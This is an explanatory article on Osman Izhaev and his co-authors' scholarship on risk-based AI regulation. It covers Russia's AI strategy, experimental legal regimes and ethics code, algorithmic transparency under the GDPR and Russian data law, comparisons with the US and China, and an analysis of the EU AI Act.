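# Osman Izhaev on risk-based AI regulation in Russian legal scholarship

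## Osman Izhaev's career, publications and view of Russia's AI rules

Osman Alikovich Izhaev is a Russian legal scholar who writes about how the law should treat artificial intelligence (AI). He holds a Candidate of Sciences degree in law, roughly the Russian counterpart of a PhD. Since 2020 he has published on AI with Dmitry Kuteynikov, and in the earlier works also with Sergey Zenin and Valerian Lebedev. They came to favour a risk-based approach, under which the law sorts AI systems by the harm they may do and places stricter duties on the people behind the riskier ones. They applied it first to the conditions for putting an AI system on the market, and later to who pays when one injures somebody.

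His main works on the subject, in order, are these:

- *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability*, by Kuteynikov, Izhaev and colleagues (2020), is an article in Russian on what people may learn about a decision that an algorithm has made about them.
- *Key approaches to the legal regulation of artificial intelligence*, by Kuteynikov, Izhaev and colleagues (2022), compares the European Union, the United States, China and Russia.
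- *Legal regulation of artificial intelligence and robotic systems*, by Kuteynikov, Izhaev and colleagues (2022), is a comparison in English, for a Venezuelan journal, of the EU, the US and China.
- *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, by Kuteynikov, Izhaev and colleagues (2022), is a monograph in Russian on delegating decisions to machines, on transparency and on liability.
- *Analysing Risk-Based Approach in the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Kuteynikov and Izhaev (2023), examines the European bill while its text was still under negotiation.
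- *Artificial Intelligence Systems and Non-Contractual Civil Liability*, by Izhaev and Kuteynikov (2024), proposes that the risk level of a system should decide which liability rule applies.

Izhaev co-wrote all six publications, so readers can't safely credit any position in them to him alone. Kuteynikov's name comes first on the first five and Izhaev's on the last.

Izhaev's affiliations in these works show that he moved from public administration into university research. In 2020, according to the article by Kuteynikov and colleagues, he was a consultant in the legal department of the Moscow City Election Commission, while his three co-authors worked at Kutafin Moscow State Law University. By 2022 he was deputy director of that university's Institute of Business Law. Zenin had meanwhile become director of the Institute of State and Law at Tyumen State University in western Siberia, and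 in 2023 Izhaev and Kuteynikov both published with Tyumen affiliations, Izhaev as a senior researcher. The journal record of the 2024 article lists Izhaev as an associate professor in the department of theoretical and public law disciplines, and Kuteynikov as head of a laboratory on social and legal approaches to AI and robotics. That article, from June 2024, is the latest work by Izhaev found in web searches in December 2026, and his post at Tyumen is the latest found. The Russian index eLibrary may list more.

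### Three terms

"Artificial intelligence" is hard to define in a statute. Izhaev and Kuteynikov point out that people use the phrase for a branch of science, a set of methods and software. They cite a Stanford University survey of 127 countries in which the number of laws containing the phrase rose from one in 2016 to 37 in 2022. They find that legislators define AI by different combinations of features: the tasks, the human role in setting them, the environment, autonomy, the capacity to learn and the imitation of human abilities. Russia's official definition, from a 2019 presidential decree, relies on the imitation of human abilities. It defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognitive functions and achieve, in specific tasks, results that match or surpass those of human intellectual work.

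The authors prefer the term *AI system*, by which they mean a technical system that can, for tasks a human has set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. This definition describes a concrete software product. The choice is partly practical, because a legislator can place duties on a product's developer, seller and owner, while a "set of technological solutions" has none of these. Their wording is close to the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which Kuteynikov and Izhaev had described in 2023 as the most widespread. They liked that such definitions identify essential attributes instead of listing techniques, which date quickly.

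A *foundation model* is a model that a developer trains on broad data at scale and that others can adapt to many tasks, such as producing text, sound or images. A general-purpose AI system is similar in that people can use it for many purposes for which nobody specifically designed it. Both are hard for lawyers to classify by risk because, as the authors note, even the developers find it hard to predict all their uses.

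The *risk-based approach* starts from the observation that AI systems differ widely in how dangerous they are. Izhaev and Kuteynikov contrast a robot vacuum cleaner with an autonomous military drone. Treating both alike would mean either requiring too much paperwork for the vacuum cleaner or almost none for the drone. The European draft, which they took as the most developed example, therefore bases a company's duties on the potential risk its system poses to human rights.

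### The Russian instruments

Russia's rules on AI grew out of a national programme for the digital economy in 2019. The authors discuss four instruments, only one of which is a statute.

The National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence to 2030, which the president approved by decree in October 2019, sets the direction of lawmaking for the decade. Izhaev and Kuteynikov remark that its list of directions omits liability for harm, and that the nearest item is a call for ethical rules on how people and AI should interact. This is true of the 2019 text, but the president amended it four months before their article appeared. According to Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025), in *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?*, a decree of 15 February 2024 raised the number of regulatory areas from nine to 28 and added, among other things, the task of settling how far the developers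 of large generative models are responsible. The amendment therefore partly addressed the omission, at least as a plan.

The second document is the Concept for regulating AI and robotics, which the government approved in August 2020 for the period to the end of 2024. In their 2022 comparison, Kuteynikov and colleagues explain that the drafters first identified legal problems that cut across the whole field, and then set tasks, some for the field in general and some for single sectors. The researchers object that the general tasks do not fully match the problems. In particular, no task deals with the transparency and accountability of algorithms, the subject of their first joint article.

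In the Concept, the government listed harm by AI systems among the problems that needed a legal answer, but it also held that the actual state of the technology called for no fundamental change in the rules on liability. Izhaev and Kuteynikov add that no act to solve the problem had followed. Neznamov and colleagues are more positive, reporting that state bodies had carried out more than half of the Concept's provisions by late 2024. Both accounts can be right, since state bodies could have carried out that many provisions without resolving the liability problem.

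The statute is Federal Law No. 258-FZ of July 2020 on experimental legal regimes, in force since 2021. In such a regime, which other countries call a regulatory sandbox, the government lifts or changes certain rules for particular participants so that they can test a technology under a set programme. In health care, for instance, AI-assisted treatment under a regime is exempt from the usual requirements on ethics committees and expert councils. On the M-11 motorway between Moscow and Saint Petersburg, a group of companies that includes the lorry maker KAMAZ and two large retailers has used a regime to test driverless freight.

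Izhaev and Kuteynikov think this law has greatly influenced the industry, because it opens the way for AI systems in medicine, transport, farming, finance, distance selling, town planning, public administration and manufacturing. They counted 12 regimes in early 2024. A year later there were 16, and *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model* (Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko, 2025) reports that 13 of them concerned unmanned vehicles. The experiments thus cover a much narrower range than the law permits, and Russian legislators can learn a good deal from them about self-driving lorries but very little about, say, automated lending or the use of AI by officials.

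The authors also noted a government bill of December 2023 that would make civil liability insurance part of each programme. Parliament passed it as Law No. 169-FZ on 8 July 2024, about three weeks after their article came out. Participants must now insure themselves against liability for harm to life, health and property, and a commission investigates when harm occurs. These duties are binding but apply only within the experiment.

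The last document is the AI Ethics Code of 2021, which an industry association, the AI Alliance, drew up with support from the government's Analytical Center and the Ministry of Economic Development. According to Buryaga and colleagues, its six principles commit signatories to putting human rights first, assessing risks before they introduce a system, keeping a human responsible for its consequences, using AI for public benefit, competing fairly while raising developers' skills, and giving honest information about what their systems can do and what may go wrong. A commission has monitored compliance since 2022. By spring 2025 the signatories included 335 businesses and 21 federal and regional agencies. Izhaev and Kuteynikov stress that the code has the legal force of a recommendation. It applies only to ethical matters that legislation and technical regulation leave open.

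### The authors' judgement

In 2024 they concluded that the Russian authorities have adopted various acts, most of them conceptual or concerned with ethics, but none that improves the general procedure for holding someone liable for harm caused by an AI system. Courts must therefore rely on the ordinary Civil Code. A year earlier, Kuteynikov and Izhaev had written that Russia, like most states, "has not yet moved from the stage of approving concepts" to making laws. They did see a basis for legislation, because the main principles of the Russian Concept, which professes a risk-based and human-centred approach, are mostly similar to those of the EU draft. However, these shared principles had not produced enforceable duties.

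The 2023 remark is sound as a judgement about general rules, but taken literally it goes too far. Law No. 258-FZ was already binding, and the authors themselves consider it important. Neznamov and colleagues list other binding rules that predate the remark: the government adapted the registration of medical products to AI software in November 2020, and a federal law of July 2023 requires the owners of websites and other online services to disclose that they use recommendation algorithms. Writing two years after the remark, Neznamov and colleagues agree that Russia lacked a general statute on AI.

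Kuteynikov and colleagues argue, partly from history, that the lack of such rules matters even if companies behave responsibly of their own accord. Their monograph goes back to the English factories of the late eighteenth century, when the state kept out of economic relations. When it did intervene, in 1799, it banned workers' unions. Protection came slowly, beginning with an 1802 act for the health of apprentices. Kuteynikov and colleagues believe that legislation could have softened most of the social damage. They also warn that law must not become a barrier that keeps people from the benefits of technical progress, but they expect little from restraint that depends on the goodwill of owners.

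The other part is evidence about the AI industry, which Izhaev and Kuteynikov take from foreign research. One study of the documentation of more than 400 companies developing generative AI found that nearly all had only marketing material and followed no technical standards. In another, researchers interviewed 27 engineers and academics working in the industry. Many thought that carrying out their organisation's guidelines on responsible AI was not part of their job, and most assumed that it was other employees' responsibility. These findings are suggestive, and the second plausibly explains how a code can fail without anyone deciding to break it. But the interview study was small, 25 of its 27 participants were from North America or Europe, and neither study tested the Russian Code.

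### The case for soft rules

Izhaev and Kuteynikov see these instruments as an unfinished policy, but other Russian authors consider them a policy in their own right. Buryaga and colleagues, of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, defend "soft law", meaning non-binding codes and declarations that guide conduct. They argue that a government can use these to indicate a direction while leaving organisations to work out their own rules, and can revise them as the technology changes. Experimental regimes then show which legal requirements are obstacles, and binding rules follow step by step. In their view, a statute passed too early fixes barriers in place before anyone knows whether they are needed. They also cite the jurists Baturin and Polubinskaya, who doubt that a legislator can regulate things whose operating principles nobody fully understands.

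That last point, about ignorance of how a system works, is a good reason not to prescribe the system's design but a poor reason to leave open who compensates an injured person, because courts will have to decide that whether or not legislators understand neural networks. The argument about timing is stronger, and the European experience lends it some support. Kuteynikov and Izhaev observed in 2023 that the European Commission's original draft did not adequately cover foundation models, which came into wide use only at the end of 2022.

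Soft rules can also gain some force. Buryaga and colleagues suggest that the state could make adherence to the Code a condition of its support for AI projects. That would give companies that want the money a reason to sign, but their incentive to comply would depend on the monitoring. The main sign of success that Buryaga and colleagues offer is the number of signatories, which doesn't measure compliance.

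Neznamov and colleagues argue for what they call a hybrid approach, which combines statutes for particular sectors, ethical codes and technical standards instead of a single act on the European model. They cite surveys of people interested in AI development in Russia, in which the share who considered regulation a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. This is evidence that the Russian rules are light enough for developers, but not that they are strict enough to protect other people. All three authors work at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which builds AI models and would have to comply with a stricter law. This does not make their inventory of Russian acts any worse, and it is fuller than Izhaev and Kuteynikov's, but their preference for flexible rules also serves their employer's interest.

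The two camps are closer than their labels suggest. Izhaev and Kuteynikov want strict rules for dangerous systems and ordinary fault-based liability for the rest, while Buryaga and colleagues take the risk to people seriously and accept that binding regulation should come in stages. They disagree about how long Russia can wait for binding rules. When both defences of the softer approach appeared in 2025, a working group of scholars, experts and industry representatives had already drafted an AI law that sorts systems by risk.

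## Explaining automated decisions and choosing a foreign model for Russia

The four authors wrote about transparency before they wrote about risk. In their 2020 article, Kuteynikov and colleagues start from the black box problem, which is that in some cases nobody can reliably reconstruct how an algorithm reached a particular decision. This concerns lawyers when the decision has legal effect, or when an official relies on it to make one that does. To appeal, people must say what is wrong with the decision, for instance that it rests on a false fact or on a criterion the law forbids. If they know only the outcome, they can't do this, so they can't use their right to appeal in practice.

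The article's examples are mostly American. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that Google showed advertisements for highly paid jobs to men six times as often as to women. Judges in some states used a program that estimated how likely a defendant was to reoffend. Journalists found it biased against Black defendants, and the company that made it refused to disclose how it assigned the scores. This program doesn't quite fit the article's definition of a black box, since the company may have known how it worked and kept this secret. The difference affects the remedy, because a legislator can force a company to disclose an explanation only if its developers have one.

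### The dispute over the GDPR

The EU regulates such decisions through its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Under Articles 13 to 15, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) must tell people that it makes such decisions and what they may lead to. It must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", though scholars disagree about how much information that requires.

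Under the broad reading, which Kuteynikov and colleagues attribute to Malgieri and Comandé and to Selbst and Powles, the controller must disclose the full logic of the decision, including technical details. Under the narrow reading, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi defend among others, the controller need only give general notice in advance of how the system works. Supporters of the narrow reading point out that the Regulation does not specify what information the controller must provide. They add that Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions, so a controller can often avoid the duty by having an employee formally approve the result.

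Most member states had not followed the broad reading in their national laws, and only a few had passed acts requiring detailed information. However, the working party of European data protection authorities held that token human involvement does not release a controller from its duties. The authors concluded that the GDPR, read literally, does not require anyone to disclose detailed information about an algorithm, but they considered the question open until practice settled it.

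Kuteynikov and colleagues exaggerate the broad reading. Kabytov and Nazarov (2025), two researchers at a Moscow institute that studies legislation for the government, describe Selbst and Powles's view differently in *Transparency of Public Administration in Context of Automated Decision-Making*. By their account, Selbst and Powles hold that the information must mean something to a person without technical training and must enable that person to act, for instance by contesting the decision. This is far from a demand for source code and quite close to what Kuteynikov and colleagues go on to propose.

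Their proposal draws on a 2019 study for the European Parliament. The researchers listed seven things an operator can be open about: the data, the algorithm, its goals, its results, the operator's own compliance checks, the parties whose interests the algorithm serves, and the personal data it uses. They advised against requiring openness about the whole algorithm, which would be expensive and explain little. They preferred measures that explain individual decisions, such as showing which variables determined the result. Kuteynikov and colleagues infer that the European approach aims to justify the decision fully and reserves disclosure of the code for cases where nothing else will explain the decision.

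American law, by contrast, had no general act on the subject. As the authors describe the difference, European law forbids whatever it does not expressly permit, while American law permits whatever it does not expressly forbid. The American rules that can help a person are spread across federal and state anti-discrimination statutes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, requires a lender to state its reasons for an adverse decision and forbids it to consider race or sex. Legislators designed such rules to counter human prejudice, and the authors doubt that the rules offer complete remedies against algorithms. A 2019 federal bill, which Congress did not pass, would have required companies to assess their systems for accuracy, bias, privacy and security, but let them choose whether to publish the results.

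### Article 16 and a refused loan

Russia's 2006 personal data law superficially resembles European law. Article 16 forbids decisions with legal consequences that rest solely on automated processing of personal data, unless the person has consented in writing or a federal law allows such decisions. Any federal law can create an exception, so the list is open-ended. The operator, the Russian counterpart of the controller, must explain the procedure for making the decision and its possible legal consequences, and must give the person an opportunity to object.

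Kuteynikov and colleagues mainly criticise the word "procedure", because an operator can describe how decisions are made without revealing what a particular one was based on. The person may object, but can't use that right in practice without knowing what to object to. Kuteynikov and colleagues want the law to guarantee people an accessible explanation of the logic behind decisions taken about them. By "logic" they mean the link between cause and effect in the particular case, which an operator can usually describe without opening the black box.

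Suppose a woman applies for a loan online and consents in writing to automated processing. The bank's program rejects her application within a minute because it counted two missed payments that belong to someone else with the same name. Under Article 16, the bank can tell her that a program compares applications with credit histories and calculates a score, that a low score leads to refusal, and that she may object. She objects that she has always paid on time, but the bank has nothing specific to check and can repeat its refusal. Under the authors' proposal, the bank would have to tell her that two missed payments, in March and April, had pushed her score below the threshold. She could then show that the debts were not hers without needing to see the program's code.

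An American borrower in her position would already be entitled to the reasons. In this case, then, the scattered American rules protect people better than the general Russian one. The contrast that Kuteynikov and colleagues draw between the systems tends to obscure this. Their monograph describes RealPage, a company that used software to match prospective tenants with criminal records. It paid $3 million for breaking the Fair Credit Reporting Act because it had not taken reasonable steps to ensure the information was accurate.

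The authors also object to the Russian law's term, "automated processing of personal data". They argue that it names an activity rather than the technology that needs regulating, and that it covers only personal data, although the systems also analyse other data. The term may also suggest that a human makes the decision, because processing data does not imply reaching a final decision. They would replace it with "automated decision-making system".

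The objection about other data matters most in practice because it concerns what the law covers. A bank might refuse a loan partly because of statistics about a district, which are not personal data about anyone. However, the new term would not close the gap that the authors had noticed in the GDPR, where the rule does not apply if an employee approves every result. Their claim that the term has proved its worth abroad was also premature. The American definition they quote comes from a Californian bill, and they later reported in the monograph that California had rejected a bill containing it.

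The monograph also raises the problem of which law should contain the new right. Its authors call the GDPR the wrong act for fully regulating algorithmic transparency, since AI is not its main subject, and they expect the EU to settle the matter in a separate law. Yet they recommend that Russia extend people's rights under personal data law, because that law applies across all sectors. This is defensible as a first step, as the law is already in force and an amendment would be short. But the new right would then depend on personal data, a limit they had objected to.

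### What the European courts and legislators did next

Practice has since settled much of what the authors left open. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice decided the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), which concerned a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan after receiving the applicant's score, and the agency, citing trade secrecy, would not reveal how it had weighted the data. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise neither company would have to give the applicant an explanation, because the lender would not know the logic and the agency would not have decided anything. The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by placing a human at the end of the process.

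In February 2025 the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of how her data had actually been used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far changes in her data would have changed the result might be. A company that invokes trade secrets must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two interests.

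Kuteynikov and colleagues were therefore right that the GDPR does not require anyone to hand over the algorithm, but too cautious in finding no duty to explain in detail. A general notice in advance is not enough for a person who asks about a decision already taken. The Court found that the existing text already provides roughly the right they thought legislators still had to spell out. A Russian court would have less text to support such a right, because Article 16 mentions only the procedure, not the logic.

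Article 86 of the EU AI Act of 2024 created a separate right to an explanation. It applies to most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk because of their use, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. If a decision based on such a system significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they may demand that the organisation using the system clearly explain the part it played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if the decision was not fully automated. According to Kabytov and Nazarov, it was added while the bill was under discussion, possibly in response to the scholarly debate. The authors were thus right to expect a separate law, although the 2021 draft they examined gave the affected person no such right.

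### The Russian debate of 2025

Kabytov and Nazarov agree with the criticism of Article 16. They note that scholars consider the European duty more specific than the Russian one, but they find both inadequate in practice. Companies plead trade secrecy, deny that the rule applies to them, or put a human nominally in charge. They also publish long privacy policies that are detailed about what data they collect but vague about why. People rarely ask for information either. In one survey, 13% of respondents did not know that they could request information about how a company processed their data, and 77% had never felt the need to. In a neural network, the output also depends on all the inputs in complicated ways, so it is hard to predict what changing one of them would do.

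They conclude that data protection law provides for an explanation of how a system works in general, but not of the individual decision. Their conclusion matches Kuteynikov and colleagues' view of Article 16. It does not fit the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling on the GDPR, which came seven months before their article appeared.

One alternative they discuss is the counterfactual explanation, which tells people what would have had to be different for them to get the result they wanted. It helps a borrower who wants to try again, and the bank doesn't have to describe its model. But Kabytov and Nazarov (2025), in *Transparency in Public Administration in the Digital Age*, point out that many different counterfactuals may be true of one decision, and that some do not show its real cause. The woman in the example might be told, correctly, that a higher income would have got her the loan, and still not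 find out about the two payments that were not hers. The demand for the actual causal link is stricter and better suited to an appeal.

Their demand is also harder to meet when the system is a black box. Kabytov and Nazarov suggest requiring models that people can interpret wherever the risk is high, along with public registers of the systems that authorities use, audits, logs and a procedure for appealing to a human. They also note the objections that such duties cost money, may expose trade secrets, may help people game the system and may slow the introduction of useful technology. They strengthen the 2020 article on one point by arguing that the law should apply whenever a decision is automated, whatever the technology, because even simple rule-based programs can do people serious harm. That favours a broad term such as "automated decision-making system" over a narrower one that covers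 only AI.

Elvira Talapina of the Institute of State and Law in Moscow starts from consumer protection. Sellers once satisfied the law by supplying information, but customers can receive a great deal of information without understanding it. Talapina (2025), in *Transparency of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, therefore defines the duty as "know + understand" and extends it to public authorities. She cites the Netherlands, where a risk model led officials to falsely accuse parents of childcare benefit fraud, and Australia, where the Robodebt programme assigned people debts they did not owe. She considers traditional private and public law inadequate and fundamentally new regulation necessary. Kuteynikov and colleagues had asked only for an amendment to an existing law. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling suggests that, for explanations at least, a well-worded older law can be quite effective.

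### Four models of regulation

In a 2022 paper in the journal of Tyumen State University, Kuteynikov and colleagues compared foreign regulatory systems and considered what Russia would take on by borrowing from each. They hold that a legislator's choice depends mainly on two aims that sometimes conflict, protecting human rights and encouraging innovation.

The EU was preparing a single law for all sectors, with duties that depend on the risk to people. The authors see this breadth as the law's benefit, because it protects people's rights wherever someone uses an AI system. The drawback is that too many requirements for developers, sellers and users could considerably slow the industry and so leave citizens worse off, at least economically. Companies would also have to keep complying with the GDPR, so the EU might regulate the same conduct twice.

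In the United States, legislators and agencies responded to problems as they arose. Members of Congress introduced 50 bills mentioning AI in 2017–2018 and 175 in 2019–2020, but only seven became law, on unconnected subjects such as the budget, research centres and defence. States passed narrower acts. Illinois, for instance, requires employers who use AI to assess video interviews to explain beforehand how the system works and get the candidate's consent. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, applied older statutes to new cases. It accused the photo storage company Everalbum of running face recognition on users' pictures without proper consent. Everalbum settled and agreed to delete the face data and any models it had built with the pictures. The authors expected the settlement to become a guide for the whole industry, because it shows that developers should check their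 data before they train anything.

They consider the American approach a deliberate policy. It has an economic benefit because newcomers can enter the industry easily, but many people may suffer harm before the courts and agencies work out how to prevent it. They misread White House guidance of 2020 as saying that where existing rules suffice, or new ones would cost too much, an agency should give up the technology or use non-regulatory measures. The guidance in fact lets the agency refrain from regulating, which fits their general picture of American policy much better.

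In 2017, China's government set out a central plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Kuteynikov and colleagues, citing researchers at Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute, stress that private firms and local authorities mostly carry it out. This approach had let China bring driverless cars, internet courts and other innovations into public life faster than the EU or the United States. But the state keeps almost unlimited opportunities to intervene in companies and uses the technology to build a unified system of control over society. Kuteynikov and colleagues think privacy in China depends more on the decisions of state bodies than on law that independent courts uphold.

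For data protection, this part of the comparison relies on China's Cybersecurity Law of 2016 and, surprisingly, omits the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. Article 24 of that law lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them and refuse decisions made by automated means alone. The authors' doubts about independent courts apply to these rights too, but on paper China had given its citizens something close to what the authors wanted for Russians.

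Russia came fourth, with the government's Concept of 2020. The authors think the Concept brings order, because it gives lawmakers a theory to work from. They also approve of its separate tasks for individual sectors, since uniform rules do not always suit a fast-changing technology. The drawback they see is that its tasks do not match the problems it identifies, above all because it sets no task on transparency. Here they return to their first subject and conclude, more firmly than in 2020, that the law should not let AI systems make legally binding decisions at all until it has dealt with their opacity. This is also their best answer to the difficulty about real black boxes, since a system that nobody can explain could not be used for such decisions.

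The comparison is based on laws and plans. The authors offer no figures to show that strict duties slow an industry or that light ones lead to more accidents, so both effects remain plausible predictions. As of 2026, their description of the EU is still accurate, and the bill they discuss is now law. Their description of the United States is also still accurate, as it has no single AI law for all sectors. Their account of China is out of date because the authorities have added binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI since 2022. The Russian Concept has also expired.

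In 2020 the authors favoured the European route for Russia, and in 2022 they warned that heavy duties on the European pattern could hold the industry back. These positions are consistent because they concern different rules. In 2020 the authors wanted Russia to borrow a right to an explanation, and the 2022 monograph repeats that advice. The warning was about the much larger set of requirements in the draft AI Act, most of which a company would have to meet before selling anything. A bank that knows its own reasons can explain a refused loan at modest cost, whereas testing, documenting and monitoring a system throughout its life is expensive even if nobody complains.

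## Sorting AI systems by risk: the analysis of the draft EU AI Act

In October 2023 Kuteynikov and Izhaev published a separate analysis of the draft AI Act. The European Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, and the European Parliament had adopted an amended version in June 2023. The authors worked mainly from the amended version, while the Parliament was still negotiating a final text with the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. They considered the draft important for Russia partly because other countries often copy EU laws, which scholars call the Brussels effect. The law would also apply directly to a Russian company whose system produced results for use in the EU.

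### Four groups of systems

The draft sorts AI systems into four groups and bans one of them. The banned group includes systems that covertly manipulate people and so cause substantial harm, systems that exploit weaknesses such as age or disability, and social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment. The Parliament's list also covers software that predicts whether a person will commit an offence, databases of faces collected indiscriminately from the internet, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and live face recognition in public places.

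A system can be classed as high-risk either because it is part of a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, or because it is used in one of eight sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, education and employment. The Parliament added a condition that systems in these eight areas must also pose a significant threat to life, safety or fundamental rights.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of the data, keep technical documentation up to date and make sure the system logs its activity. It must also make the system accurate and secure, and design it so that people can understand and control it. Some systems also need an entry in a public database and an assessment of their impact on fundamental rights.

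Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment. In the internal form, the provider checks the system and its own procedures against the requirements. In the external form, a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to do such checks, examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation. Kuteynikov and Izhaev expected the external form to be rare, used where no suitable technical standards existed or where a provider volunteered for it. They thought that volunteering could benefit providers, because customers would know that a public agency had guaranteed the product's safety. This overstates the assurance customers would get, since many notified bodies are private testing firms, and they certify that a product met the requirements when they examined it, without guaranteeing that it is safe.

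The main duty for limited-risk systems is transparency. People must know when they are dealing with a machine, and whoever publishes a deepfake must label it. The draft imposes no new duties for low-risk systems but encourages their developers to adopt voluntary codes. The authors doubt that disclosure alone is enough. They cite research in which people's view of an AI system depended heavily on what they had heard about it, and infer that flattering advertising can easily make users less cautious. They would therefore require instructions and interfaces to warn of possible harm.

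### What the authors find wrong with the draft

Their general objection is that such a classification quickly becomes outdated. Legislators write the list with certain products in mind and have to revise it when those products change, as happened when foundation models spread during the negotiations.

Some of the bans are also vague. The draft forbids "subliminal techniques" without defining them, and the authors illustrate the difficulty with smart glasses. The glasses openly influence the wearer by showing pictures and playing music, but they can also covertly read the wearer's emotions from eye movements, heartbeat, blood pressure and electrical activity in the brain. If the wearer then makes a harmful decision, it would be hard to prove that a subliminal technique was involved, and harder still to prove that it distorted the person's behaviour. The example needs one more step, because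 reading emotions does not in itself influence anyone. The manipulation begins when the glasses use those readings to select the next picture. This strengthens the authors' point, because the wearer sees every picture without knowing why it was selected.

The authors want clear criteria for every ban, so that developers know where the limits are and authorities can't declare a system illegal arbitrarily. Human rights organisations wanted more from the negotiations, including a right to appeal against decisions by AI systems, compensation for victims and tighter limits on the police and migration authorities. The authors report these demands but don't include them in their own conclusions.

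Their most important criticism is that the draft places its duties mainly on whoever puts a system on the market. That works when one company designs and sells the product, but developers of the most powerful foundation models keep them private and sell access through a software interface (an API). Customers who build products with such a model can't see its full source code or training data, and can't improve or correct it. A law that applies only to the seller of the finished product may therefore place duties on a company that can't fulfil them.

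### Risk, life cycle and autonomy

Kuteynikov and Izhaev propose varying the requirements by a system's level of risk, the stage of its life (development, deployment or use) and its degree of autonomy. They include autonomy because they expected foundation models to lead within a few years to agents that act on a person's behalf, including in ways that have legal effect. The law could then require a trial in a regulatory sandbox for some systems, an independent audit for others, and only an internal check or a company's own risk management rules for the rest.

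Suppose one company trains a large language model and sells access to it, and a second company uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants from their applications. An employer buys the tool, which ranks people lower if they have a gap in their employment, and many of these people are mothers. Under the Commission's original draft, the maker of the tool was the provider of a high-risk system and was responsible for the quality of its data. It could test the rankings, but it could not inspect the model's training data or retrain the model. The model's developer could do both, but the draft did not require it to do either.

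Under the article's proposal, the model's developer would have to check its data and test the model during development. The second company would test the rankings before selling the tool, and the employer would have duties while using it. The tool's autonomy would affect how strict these duties are. The article does not say which duties apply at each level of autonomy, but one way to apply it would be to require an internal check if a recruiter reads every application and only consults the ranking, and an outside audit if the tool rejects candidates by itself.

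The draft calls an organisation that uses an AI system professionally a "deployer", which includes an employer that simply buys a hiring tool. Kuteynikov and Izhaev wrongly take the term to mean companies that use AI systems in their own products, which would leave out such an employer. The definition has to cover employers because nobody else can see how recruiters treat the tool's rankings.

The authors identify a real gap but do not consider the administrative burden of the proposal. They cite a Chinese white paper that suggests three levels of autonomy. Combined with three life-cycle stages and the three groups of permitted systems, these levels would make 27 combinations, and a small company would have to work out which ones applied to it. Many combinations could share the same rules, but somebody would still have to decide which.

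### Their position on foundation models

In 2023 the EU institutions disagreed about how to treat foundation models. The Commission's text had no special rules for them. The Council's version added requirements for general-purpose AI systems, and the Parliament's version put separate duties on the developers of foundation models. They would have to reduce foreseeable harm, check their training data and keep technical documents for ten years. Developers of generative AI would also have to disclose which copyrighted material they had used.

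Kuteynikov and Izhaev support separate rules for foundation models and general-purpose systems. They say the law on foundation models should take account of the different companies that handle a model during its life. For general-purpose systems, they say duties should depend on risk, with the strictest duties for the most advanced systems. They think developers could cope with such rules, citing a Stanford study that rated leading models against twelve of the draft's requirements and found compliance between 25% and 75%.

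The authors reject a rival scheme by The Future Society, a think tank on AI policy. It would divide the field into generative AI systems (more than 400 providers), foundation models (about 14) and frontier models (about 10). Providers in the top tier would undergo internal and external audits, report regularly to the EU's AI Office and be fully transparent. The authors object that the scheme has too few groups and relies too much on current technology. They are right about the technology, because what only ten companies can build today may be an ordinary product in a few years. Their complaint about the number of groups is weaker, because they never say how many would be enough and they also single out "frontier" systems for the strictest treatment.

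They make several further proposals:

- The most capable systems and models may eventually need an independent audit and a licence before they reach the market.
- Researchers should have access to models in order to look for dangers. The draft offered this only within regulatory sandboxes.
- People should be able to refuse the use of their data for training. Some companies already offered this voluntarily.
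- The law should set extra conditions for releasing models under open licences, under which anyone may download and change them. Developers of market-leading models might not be allowed to release them in this way at all, because of the risk of leaks and misuse.

Alongside these demands, the authors welcome much that makes the draft less burdensome. They call the Parliament's extra condition for high-risk systems a major step in liberalising the rules for business, and they approve of a short high-risk list and of internal checks in most cases. This is consistent with their demands, because they want to spare ordinary products and reserve the expensive controls for a few very capable ones. However, an internal check depends on the provider's honesty and competence, and the authors themselves cite other scholars' view that effective verification needs an independent auditor. They do not explain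 why a hiring tool, which can harm many people without being especially powerful, should not need one.

### The Act as adopted

The Act became law in 2024 as Regulation 2024/1689. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a staff research note on the timetable last updated in October 2026, says the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Kuteynikov and Izhaev had asked for a similar separation.

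Every provider of a general-purpose model must now draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 53, it must also give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own systems. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale across the EU market. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, test it by deliberately trying to make it fail, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

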